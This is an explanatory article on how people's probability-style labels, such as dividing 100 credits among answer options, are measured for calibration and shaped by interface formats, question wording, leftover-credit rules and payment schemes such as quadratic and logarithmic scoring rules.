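# Calibration of graded human labels, and the effect of ambiguous prompts on them

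## What a credit allocation is and how its calibration is measured

A credit allocation is a label that a person makes by dividing a fixed total, usually 100 credits, among the possible answers to a question. Developers pay or ask people, called labellers, to judge items, and use their judgements to train or test machine-learning models. Suppose a labeller is asked which country the Danube rises in, and the options are Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Hungary. A labeller who thinks it is Germany but is not certain might put 70 credits on Germany, 20 on Austria, 10 on Switzerland and none on Hungary. The developer divides each number by 100 and treats the results as probabilities.

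The idea is older than modern machine learning. The statistician Bruno de Finetti once suggested that schoolchildren answer test questions by distributing five gold stars among the options. Annotation software now offers this format. For example, the documentation page *Soft Label / Probability Distribution* for the annotation tool Potato describes a slider for each option and a default total of 100 across all of them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026), which tests how well language models imitate people, labellers divided a fixed number of balls among the options and had to place every ball before submitting.

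Most labelling tasks ask for a single answer, which discards the labeller's doubt. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give an extreme case in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. If every labeller is 51% sure that a picture shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another, all of them name the first, and the dataset records a unanimous vote however many labellers there are. Where first choices do differ, a developer can recover some of the doubt by collecting single choices from many people per item. Collins and colleagues compared their soft labels for small photographs with an earlier set that had about 51 single choices per image. Their labels were fairly similar with only about 6 labellers per image, though the amount of uncertainty in the two sets correlated only moderately, at about 0.6, and each judgement took considerably longer.

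Their task closely resembled a credit allocation. Labellers gave a probability for the most likely label, could also give one for the second most likely, and ticked any impossible labels. The researchers then spread the remaining probability over the other labels. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a similar method for text, in which labellers give one main label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an optional second label.

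Written out for K options, a hard label is a list of K numbers with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A soft label is a list of shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$, none of them negative, with $\sum_k p_k = 1$. The Danube allocation is the soft label (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0); the hard label from the same person would be (1, 0, 0, 0). When M labellers judge the same item, the developer can average their shares:

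$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

If each labeller puts all their credit on one option, this average is the proportion of votes for each option. A share of 0.70 can therefore come from one person who is 70% sure, or from ten people of whom seven chose that option.

### Calibration, the calibration curve and ECE

Checking whether the shares work as probabilities usually requires an answer key, meaning a record of which option counts as correct for each item. Take the option with the most credits as the labeller's answer, and its share as the labeller's confidence. The labeller is calibrated if

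$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that answers with 70 credits behind them are correct 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied this definition to models, and it carries over to people without change. Overconfidence means that the stated probabilities are higher than the share of answers that prove correct. Underconfidence is the reverse.

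People rarely state the same number often enough for a separate check at each value of p, so researchers sort answers into confidence bands. The calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots the accuracy in each band against the confidence in it. A calibrated labeller's curve lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident labeller's curve runs below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

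$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that band. The table shows this calculation for a labeller who answers 100 questions.

| Credits on the chosen answer | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
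|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | | **0.07** |

Mean confidence is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.72, accuracy is 0.65, and ECE is 0.07. The labeller is overconfident at 90 and 70 credits and calibrated at 50.

In this example ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because no two bands err in opposite directions. When bands do err in opposite directions, the two measures differ. For example, if 80% of 50 answers at 90 credits are right, and 70% of 50 answers at 60 credits are right, the ECE with two bands is 0.10. With one wide band, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) treats this sensitivity to the choice of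 bands as a basic weakness of the measure, and proposes comparing a model with human judgements item by item instead.

### Calibration is not informativeness

A labeller can be calibrated without giving useful credits. Suppose a second labeller gives the same 100 answers but puts 65 credits on the chosen option every time. Since 65 of the answers are right, the ECE is zero, but the credits no longer help the developer separate the stronger answers from the weaker ones. Similarly, on a test where each of four options is correct equally often, a person could be perfectly calibrated by putting 25 credits on every option without reading the questions. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove more generally that a classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of each class is calibrated.

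The Brier score takes both properties into account. For answers that are either right or wrong it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer i, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. In the example, each right answer at 90 credits adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81; at 70 credits the amounts are 0.09 and 0.49, and at 50 credits every answer adds 0.25. The total is 21.8, so the score is 0.218. The second labeller, who always states 65, scores 0.2275. The overconfident labeller does better than the calibrated one.

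The reason becomes visible when the score is in parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973. With $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, it reads

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

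The equation is exact when all answers in a band have the same stated confidence, as they do here. Forecasters often call the first two parts reliability and resolution; *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) also uses the terms miscalibration and discrimination. For the first labeller, the parts are 0.0070 − 0.0165 + 0.2275 = 0.2180. For the second, the calibration and discrimination parts are both zero, so the score equals the uncertainty part. If the developer replaced the first labeller's 90s with 80s and the 70s with 60s, the calibration part would fall to zero and the score would fall to 0.211, but this kind of relabelling could not give the second labeller any discrimination.

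The discrimination part ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns full probability to the wrong answer on every yes-or-no question. Its discrimination is as high as possible and its calibration is as bad as possible, so the two parts need to be read together. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same split for every strictly proper score, not only squared error.

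Small samples inflate the calibration part, and a hundred answers is a small sample for judging one person's calibration. A perfectly calibrated labeller who used 90, 70 and 50 credits as often as the one in the table would still have a calibration part of 0.0055 on average, by chance alone. Siegert's correction for this bias reduces the calibration part in the example from 0.0070 to about 0.0003.

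### The top option and the whole allocation

These calculations use only the largest share in each allocation. A developer who trains a model on the labels uses all of them, and for that purpose a stricter condition is relevant. Among all items with the same allocation $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, each option should be correct as often as its share states:

$$P(\text{option } k \text{ is correct} \mid \text{allocation} = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

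*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) illustrates calibration with 20 four-option questions, each with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. For the shares to match exactly how often each option is correct, the first option must be correct on 12 questions, the second on 4, and the third and fourth on 2 each.

A predictor can be calibrated for its top option without being calibrated for the whole distribution. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a predictor for three options that always gives 0.6 to one, 0.3 to another and 0.1 to the last. Its top option is correct 60% of the time, matching its prediction. But when it predicts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and when it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The predictor also passes a separate check of each option, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025)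 calls class-wise calibration. The first option, for example, has a share of 0.1 in both predictions, and its true frequencies of 0.2 and 0 average to 0.1. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) states that the error for the whole distribution is at least as large as the class-wise error, which is at least as large as the error for the top option. With only two options, the three notions of calibration are equivalent.

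The smaller shares can matter a lot in practice. Vaicenavicius and colleagues mention a car whose camera system gives 0.9 to "no creature" in two outputs, with the other 0.1 going to a person in one and to an animal in the other. Checking only the top option doesn't distinguish these outputs, but the car might need to react to them differently.

Testing the whole allocation is hard because the same allocation has to recur many times, and there are 176,851 ways to divide 100 whole credits among four options. The Brier score partly avoids this problem because it extends to all the shares without bands. For one item it becomes $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. With Germany as the correct option, the Danube allocation scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

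### The answer key and other people's answers

Credits can be checked against an answer key or against the answers other people give. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers read a language model's probabilities in two ways, as the chance that its answer is right and as the share of people who would give that answer. Credits can be read in the same two ways. Under the first reading, seven in ten answers that receive 70 credits, as "Germany" does here, should be right, and a researcher can test this only over many questions. Under the second, 70 people in 100 would answer "Germany", and a researcher can test this on a single question by asking 100 people. The usual measure for the second test is a distance between the credit shares and the shares of people, for instance $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - \pi_k|$, where $p_k$ is the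 share of credits on option k and $\pi_k$ is the share of people who choose it.

The labeller may have had neither reading in mind. One of Potato's sample instructions is to distribute points "based on how much each applies", and another is for labellers to reflect their uncertainty. Under the first instruction, a labeller who has no doubts about a review that is 60% praise and 40% complaint could still give "positive" 60 credits.

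The two standards differ even on questions with one clear answer. If 70% of people know a fact and they answer independently, the majority of a large crowd will nearly always be right, but its vote share will stay near 0.70. Singer and colleagues compared vote shares with answer keys on 39 datasets of human labels and found that the majority vote was underconfident in this way, with an average ECE of about 12 percentage points. Each label in these datasets is a single choice, so the result concerns the spread of a crowd's answers, not the credits of any one labeller.

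An ambiguous prompt makes the standards differ more, because people who read it differently give different answers while the key records only one. The answer to "Which is the largest US state?" is Alaska by area and California by population. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on about 1,500 pairs of sentences, using judgements from 100 people per pair on whether the second sentence followed from the first. It tested a hypothetical predictor that reproduces the people's vote shares exactly. When checked against the majority answer, this predictor was always right, yet its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Its error was zero when checked against the spread of answers. The dataset consists of items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so a gap of this size is not typical of labelling in general.

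Improving calibration against one standard can also worsen it against the other. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with one ambiguous group of items. In that group, 70% of labels name one class and 30% name another, but the key always records the first. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit the key lowered its ECE against the key from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its ECE against labels drawn from the full spread, from 6.26% to 9.64%.

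When the options are two responses to a prompt, developers usually turn labellers' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores from a reward model trained on such comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that only the difference between the scores affects this probability, and that Bradley–Terry assumes no differences between labellers. A 70–30 split therefore corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85 whether it comes from one hesitant person or from ten who disagree.

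## How the question and the interface shape the numbers

The answer format limits which beliefs a labeller can record. An interface can record the Danube allocation of 70, 20, 10 and 0 only if it has a total large enough to express those shares and a place to enter each one. Many interfaces lack one or the other.

### Points, balls, sliders and words

In *MOTIVEBENCH*, a test of how well language models infer people's motives, Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) had labellers divide only six whole points over six options, giving more points to more correct options. The Danube belief would become 4, 1, 1 and 0, which erases the difference between Austria and Switzerland. The scale also has nothing between five points (83%) and six (100%). A labeller who is 90% sure of every answer, and right 90% of the time, would have an ECE of about 0.07 at best, purely because of the format.

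Coarse points mattered little for Yong and colleagues' purpose. They added up five labellers' points for each question and took the option with the highest total as the consensus, which matched the prepared answer on 93% of 600 questions. They also told labellers to mark a question as unreasonable if three or more options deserved equally high scores, treating that many good answers as a fault in the question.

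*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* gave labellers more balls to allocate when a question had more options: 10 for two options, 12 for three or four, 15 for five and 20 for more. The share represented by one ball therefore fell from 10% to 5%. The questions were matters of opinion, such as which social trend worries the labeller most, so they had no answer key. The researchers also converted each allocation into a hard label by taking the option with the most balls. Ties went to the option listed first, so an even split between two options always counted as a choice of the first.

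A slider gives much finer steps but usually covers one statement at a time. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, showed labellers pairs of sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true given the first. Their slider had 10,000 steps, and they converted its position x into a probability with a logistic curve:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-5000)}}$$

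The curve gives more of the slider to probabilities near 0 and 1, where people are especially sensitive to small differences. If β were 0.001, moving the slider from 5,000 to 6,000 would raise the probability by 23 percentage points, while moving it from 9,000 to 10,000 would raise it by about one. The researchers tuned β in pilots and used different values for the two halves of the scale, so the recorded probability depends on the curve as well as on where the labeller set the slider.

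The finer scale recorded differences that categories hide. An existing dataset gives the same label, "neutral", to five sentences paired with "A man is singing into a microphone." Using the slider, labellers gave 95% to "A man performs a song" and 0.6% to a sentence about him singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. The ratings were noisy, though. When the same pool of labellers rated the development set again, without anyone seeing a pair twice, the new averages differed from the old ones by about 28 percentage points (root mean square).

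A single slider doesn't record how the remaining probability divides among the other answers. Jiang and colleagues compared slider labels with 100 single choices per sentence pair. To turn the choices into one number, they counted "follows" as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "contradicts" as 0. A pair for which 20 people choose "follows" and 80 choose "contradicts" therefore scores 0.2, the same as a pair for which everyone chooses "neither". Such splits were rare in their data, and the converted choices correlated with the slider labels at about 0.70, although the slider labels came from only two or three people per pair.

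The bird-photograph dataset CUB-S uses draggable bars, which let a labeller shape the whole distribution on screen. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) tested graphical answers in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*. They controlled what each person saw, so they could compute the right answers. People were more accurate when they drew the distribution than when they stated figures about it directly.

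Verbal grades such as "probably" are quick to give, but a developer has to decide what number each word stands for. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested a scheme that assigns a numerical range to each phrase. Their 1,202 participants read probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. Participants who saw numbers, with or without words, agreed better with the scheme and separated low from high probabilities better than those who saw only words. Adding words to the numbers did not help further. The experiment tested readers, but a developer who converts a labeller's "probably" into 0.7 also has to interpret a verbal probability.

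The table shows what happens to the Danube belief in each format.

| Format | Germany | Austria | Switzerland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 credits | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 balls | 9 (75%) | 2 (17%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| 6 points | 4 (67%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 0 |
| Slider for "It is Germany" | 70% | no record | no record | no record |
| Top two answers with probabilities | 70% | 20% | no record | no record |
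| Verbal grade | "probably" | no record | no record | no record |

### CIFAR-10S: few labellers, long answers

In 2022, Collins and colleagues collected soft labels for 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection in ten classes such as truck, frog and ship. Most were photographs on which labellers had disagreed strongly in CIFAR-10H, an earlier set of labels in which each person chose a single class per photograph. The team recruited 248 people in the United States, paid them $8 to $9 an hour, and showed each of them 27 photographs, two of them repeats. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, contains 6,200 soft labels.

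The researchers asked for probabilities for at most two classes because about 77% of the photographs in CIFAR-10H had votes for only two classes.

The instructions also asked labellers to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" would respond, which changes what the number estimates. Suppose a labeller is certain that a blurred shape is a truck but expects 30 people in 100 to call it an automobile. The labeller should enter 70 for truck under this instruction, but 100 if asked for their own certainty. A labeller who follows the instruction well can therefore look underconfident when scored against an answer key. The CIFAR-10S numbers are closer to forecasts of vote shares, so they are more naturally judged against the actual vote shares in CIFAR-10H.

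The detailed answers took a median of 32 seconds per photograph, against about 1.8 seconds for a single choice. At those speeds, six detailed answers take 192 seconds and 51 single choices take about 92, so the method needed far fewer people but about twice as much labelling time. However, the 1.8 seconds exclude a training phase that the CIFAR-10H labellers went through.

Collins and colleagues then trained image classifiers on 7,000 photographs, of which 900 had soft labels and the rest kept their original hard labels. The table gives results on 3,000 other photographs with CIFAR-10H labels. Cross-entropy is high when a model gives little probability to the classes that people chose. Lower is better in both columns.

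| Labels on the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| *Averaged over labellers* | | |
| Original hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Equal shares for all ten classes | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.325 | 0.201 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1.369 | 0.203 |
| *One labeller's answer at a time* | | |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.293 | 0.194 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1.281 | 0.184 |
| Two classes named, equal shares | 1.300 | 0.180 |
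| Two classes with probabilities, rest spread evenly | 1.287 | 0.180 |

With averaged labels, 6 detailed answers did about as well as 51 single choices. But labels that gave every class an equal share, and so carried no information about the photograph, led to the same calibration error as CIFAR-10S. Much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from softening the hard labels, however it is done. People's judgements did improve cross-entropy, which was clearly worse with equal shares. Label smoothing, which automatically spreads a small fixed part of every hard label evenly across the classes, needs no human probabilities and reached a calibration error of 0.175, though its cross-entropy was 1.368.

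For the last rows, Collins and colleagues tested whether the probabilities themselves were useful by replacing them with an even split between the two classes each labeller had named. Cross-entropy rose from 1.281 to 1.300. They took this as evidence that the probabilities help, but the 95% intervals are about ±0.06, several times the difference. They estimate that six labellers would take 77 seconds in total to name two classes each, compared with 192 seconds for the full set of questions.

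The soft labels had a clearer advantage when each photograph had only one labeller. In that setting, a model's loss on images altered to mislead it was 12.6 when trained on CIFAR-10S labels and 19.2 when trained on single choices. The classifiers were small networks with mid-2010s designs, trained from scratch, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current language models.

### What happens to the leftover credits

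A labeller who enters 70 for truck and 20 for automobile leaves 10 of the 100 credits unassigned. Collins and colleagues tried two rules for assigning them. One spreads the 10 credits evenly over the eight remaining classes, and the other spreads them over only the remaining classes that the labeller did not rule out, here ship and airplane. A developer could also drop the 10 credits and rescale the rest to 100.

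| Rule | Truck | Automobile | Ship | Airplane | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all eight | 70 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Spread over the two not ruled out | 70 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rescale | 77.8 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice can determine how well the labeller scores, even though the two numbers they typed stay the same. The logarithmic score, a common proper scoring rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the share on the correct option, so lower is better. If the photograph shows a ship, the score is 4.4 under the first rule, 3.0 under the second and infinite after rescaling. If it shows a cat, the second rule gives an infinite score too.

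The two rules that Collins and colleagues tried in training gave almost the same cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10H test labels, 1.287 for the even spread and 1.281 for the second rule. The gap was wider on 100 photographs with held-out CIFAR-10S labels (2.437 against 2.355), but the researchers had built those test labels with the second rule, so the test favoured models trained with it.

Some labellers gave all 100 credits to one or two classes without ticking all the others as impossible. The researchers treated the unticked classes as possible and reserved 10% of the probability for them, so an entry of 100 for truck went into the dataset as about 90. They chose 10% because it worked best for the models on a validation set. A calibration test of such labels therefore partly tests that choice, and testing the labellers' own calibration requires the numbers they typed.

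An interface that blocks submission until the labeller has placed every credit needs no rule for handling unplaced credits. But labellers must then place the last 10 credits even if they have no idea where those credits belong.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People who can type any number from 0 to 100 still favour a few of them, especially 0, 50 and 100. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) tested how much the format contributes to this in an online survey of a representative Dutch sample. Respondents who marked a point on a visual scale used 0%, 50% and 100% less often than those who typed a number.

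The effect of rounding depends on the score used. Suppose a labeller is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, gets 95 of them right, and rounds every entry up to 100 credits. ECE rises from zero to 0.05, while the Brier score increases only slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.05. The logarithmic score becomes infinite at the first wrong answer.

An entry of 50 may not stand for a probability at all. Surveys that asked people for their chance of dying from causes such as breast cancer had found a peak at 50, although such deaths are fairly unlikely. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies and traced the peak to the open-ended format. It vanished when they offered a scale with explicit response options. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying that they have no idea. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, numbers were also less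 prone to this effect than words.

Researchers can ask respondents which meaning they intended. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances.

A follow-up question of this kind would suit credit allocations with two options, where an even split can mean that the labeller finds the evidence balanced or has no evidence. With four options, a split of 25 credits each is ambiguous in the same way. A split of 50, 50, 0 and 0 is more informative, since the labeller has at least ruled out two answers.

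Chen and colleagues checked how people used the scale before hiring them. Their qualification test had ten items, seven based on published odds of everyday events and three with definite probabilities, such as a tossed coin coming up heads. On each of those three, the answer could differ from the correct probability y by at most a quarter of y or of 1 − y, whichever was smaller. This allowed 37.5% to 62.5% for the coin, but only 3% to 5% for an event with a 4% chance. Across the whole test, answers also had to reach a Pearson correlation above 0.7 and a rank correlation above 0.4. Forty people passed and did all the labelling.

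The test catches people who cannot express a probability they know. Someone who writes 50 for "no idea" would still pass the coin item, so the items with odds far from one half matter more. A labeller can also state a coin's odds correctly but misjudge how often their own answers are right.

### How the list of options pulls the credits

The wording of a question can change the probability people give, even when the correct answer stays the same. For example, people can be asked for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" or that "the hottest day next week will be Sunday". The first wording suggests two cases, Sunday or not, and people's answers lean towards 1/2. The second suggests seven, one for each day, and their answers lean towards 1/7. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

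Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed the effect in five studies, for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. They suggest that people start by giving everything on the list an equal probability and then adjust too little. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Labellers in a credit allocation do a task that closely resembles the ones in these studies, because they see every option at once and must make the shares add up.

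The finding has held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 participants in the United States, repeating four experiments from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003). According to the research-review platform Peer Community In, the effect appeared in most scenarios but was weaker than in the originals.

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, gives a formula for the pull. In this model, a person wants to report shares $\mu_i$ that are close to their real beliefs $\pi_i$, but also wants to stay noncommittal, which means keeping the shares even. A number λ sets the weight on the first aim and 1 − λ the weight on the second. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, as the measure of closeness, and entropy as the measure of evenness, the person minimises

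$$\lambda \sum_i \mu_i \ln\frac{\mu_i}{\pi_i} + (1-\lambda)\sum_i \mu_i \ln \mu_i \;=\; \sum_i \mu_i \ln \mu_i - \lambda \sum_i \mu_i \ln \pi_i$$

Among shares that sum to one, the minimum lies at

$$\mu_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{\lambda}}$$

When λ is 1, the person reports their beliefs exactly, and when λ is 0, every option gets the same share. In most experiments, the fitted value is between 0 and 1.

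As an example of splitting an option, suppose a labeller believes with probability 0.70 that the Danube rises in Germany. The first version of the question offers "Germany" and "another country". The second splits "another country" into "Austria", to which the labeller assigns 0.20, and "a country other than Germany or Austria", to which they assign 0.10.

| λ | Credits on Germany, two options | Credits on Germany, three options |
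|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52 |
| 0 | 50 | 33 |

At λ = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the split takes 8 credits from Germany and raises the total for all other countries from 40 to 48, even though the labeller's belief has not changed. An option that hardly anyone believes also receives credits. If the labeller's beliefs over four options were 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01, the last option would receive about 6 credits. A developer who adds absurd options to catch careless labellers will therefore take credits away from the plausible ones.

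The pull makes a labeller look less confident, which could hide overconfidence or create apparent underconfidence, depending on the list. One constant can't correct for the pull in every case. When Suleymanov fitted the model to judgements about coin flips, a single λ improved the overall fit, but for some ways of grouping the outcomes it did worse than assuming people report their beliefs exactly. Letting λ vary with the grouping fitted the data much better. A developer who estimates the pull on a four-option question would therefore have to estimate it again for a six-option one.

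## Whether payment rewards honest allocations

Labellers who are paid for accuracy have a reason to choose whichever allocation earns them the most, even if the interface lets them state their beliefs exactly. Under the most obvious payment scheme, that allocation does not match their beliefs.

If the developer pays one cent for each credit on the correct option, a labeller earns the most on average by putting every credit on the likeliest option, even if they are only 51% sure of it. This is because each credit earns, on average, its option's probability in cents. For example, a labeller might believe that three options are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing 100 credits honestly earns 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 cents on average, while putting all 100 on the first option earns 60 cents. A developer who paid this way would get hard labels and might wrongly conclude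 that the labellers were overconfident.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Proper scoring rules remove the reason to exaggerate, because honest reports earn the most on average. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives two examples, the quadratic rule and the logarithmic rule. Let $p_k$ be the labeller's belief in option k and $q_k$ the share they report. The quadratic rule rewards credits on the correct option c but subtracts an amount that grows as the credits become more concentrated:

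$$S(q,c) = 2q_c - \sum_j q_j^2$$

The labeller doesn't know which option is correct, so the expected payment is an average over their beliefs:

$$\sum_k p_k\,S(q,k) = 2\sum_k p_k q_k - \sum_k q_k^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 - \sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

The labeller controls only the last term, which is zero when the report matches the labeller's belief and lowers the payment otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, the payment is one minus the Brier score for the whole allocation, so a developer who already computes Brier scores can use them to set payments.

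When there are more than two options and the payment $f(q_c)$ depends only on the share placed on the correct option, only a logarithmic rule rewards honest allocations. The labeller chooses shares that sum to one and maximise the expected payment, $\sum_k p_k f(q_k)$. At the best allocation, moving a small share from one option to another cannot increase the expected payment, so $p_k f'(q_k)$ must be the same for every option. Honest reports, with $q_k = p_k$, meet this condition for all beliefs only if $f'(q)$ is proportional to $1/q$, which gives $f(q) = a + b \ln q$ with $b$ positive. With only two options, other formulas also work, because the share on one option fixes the share on the other.

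The table shows the expected payment for a labeller with beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a = 0 and b = 1 in the logarithmic rule.

| Allocation | Share on the correct option | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 (honest) | 0.46 | **0.46** | **−0.90** |
| 80, 15, 5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| 100, 0, 0 | **0.60** | 0.20 | −∞ |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

A developer can add a constant to either rule, or multiply it by a positive number, without changing which report is best. Adding 1 to the quadratic score and halving the result keeps every payment between 0 and 1. Adding a constant can't remove the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty, so a developer who pays by that rule has to require at least about one credit on every option. Researchers have used a logarithmic rule to score people who judge debates.

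Honest allocations earn the most on average, but the advantage may be small. With a maximum bonus of $1 per question, the rescaled quadratic rule pays an honest labeller 73 cents on average. A labeller with the same beliefs who moves 10 credits from the second option to the favourite earns one cent less. Splitting the credits equally, which doesn't require reading the question, earns 67 cents.

Payment can also reward dishonest answers if the rule scores only a labeller's confidence in one answer. Many interfaces ask for one answer and a confidence q in it. The rescaled quadratic rule then pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $1-q^2$ if it is wrong. A labeller who is 60% sure that the Danube rises in Germany, and says so, expects 76% of the bonus. The same labeller could collect all of it by naming Hungary with 0% confidence. Scoring the whole allocation prevents this because the labeller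 spreads credits over all the options instead of choosing one to be scored on.

Multiple-choice tests of language models rarely use these rules. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so guessing can't lower a model's score. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models with six alternative scoring schemes from education, including one in which the model allocates probability across the options and is scored by the Brier rule. This scheme changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the standard instructions did, so it measures something that accuracy alone does not. But the test-takers were models following a prompt, so the results don't show whether paid people report honestly.

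### Risk and hedging

The derivations assume that labellers care only about their average payment. A labeller who dislikes risk will accept a lower average to avoid a low payment, and can do so by spreading the credits more evenly. Suppose the labeller is 80% sure of one of two options, and the bonus is again $1.

| Credits on the likelier option | Payment if it is correct | Payment if it is wrong | Average |
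|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 cents | 36 cents | 84 cents |
| 70 | 91 cents | 51 cents | 83 cents |
| 50 | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |

Going from 80 to 70 credits raises the worse payment by 15 cents and lowers the average payment by one cent. If the labeller values money by its square root, a common way to model caution, the best report is about 74 credits. The labeller would then look underconfident despite knowing how sure they are.

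*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a correction for this. If h is a proper rule for people who care only about their average payment, then paying $u^{-1}(h)$ makes honesty optimal for a person who values money by a function u. In the square-root example, the developer would square each payment in dollars, turning 96 and 36 cents into 92 and 13. But the developer has to know u, which differs between labellers.

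Economists avoid this problem with the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013. Instead of 96 or 36 cents, the labeller gets a 96% or 36% chance of one fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

### What happens when people see the incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. They told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to report the chance of red. The prize was $8, and all students learned that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning it. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed only in what else they learned about the payment. A report counted as false if it differed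 from the stated chance.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a verbal description of the prize draw | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

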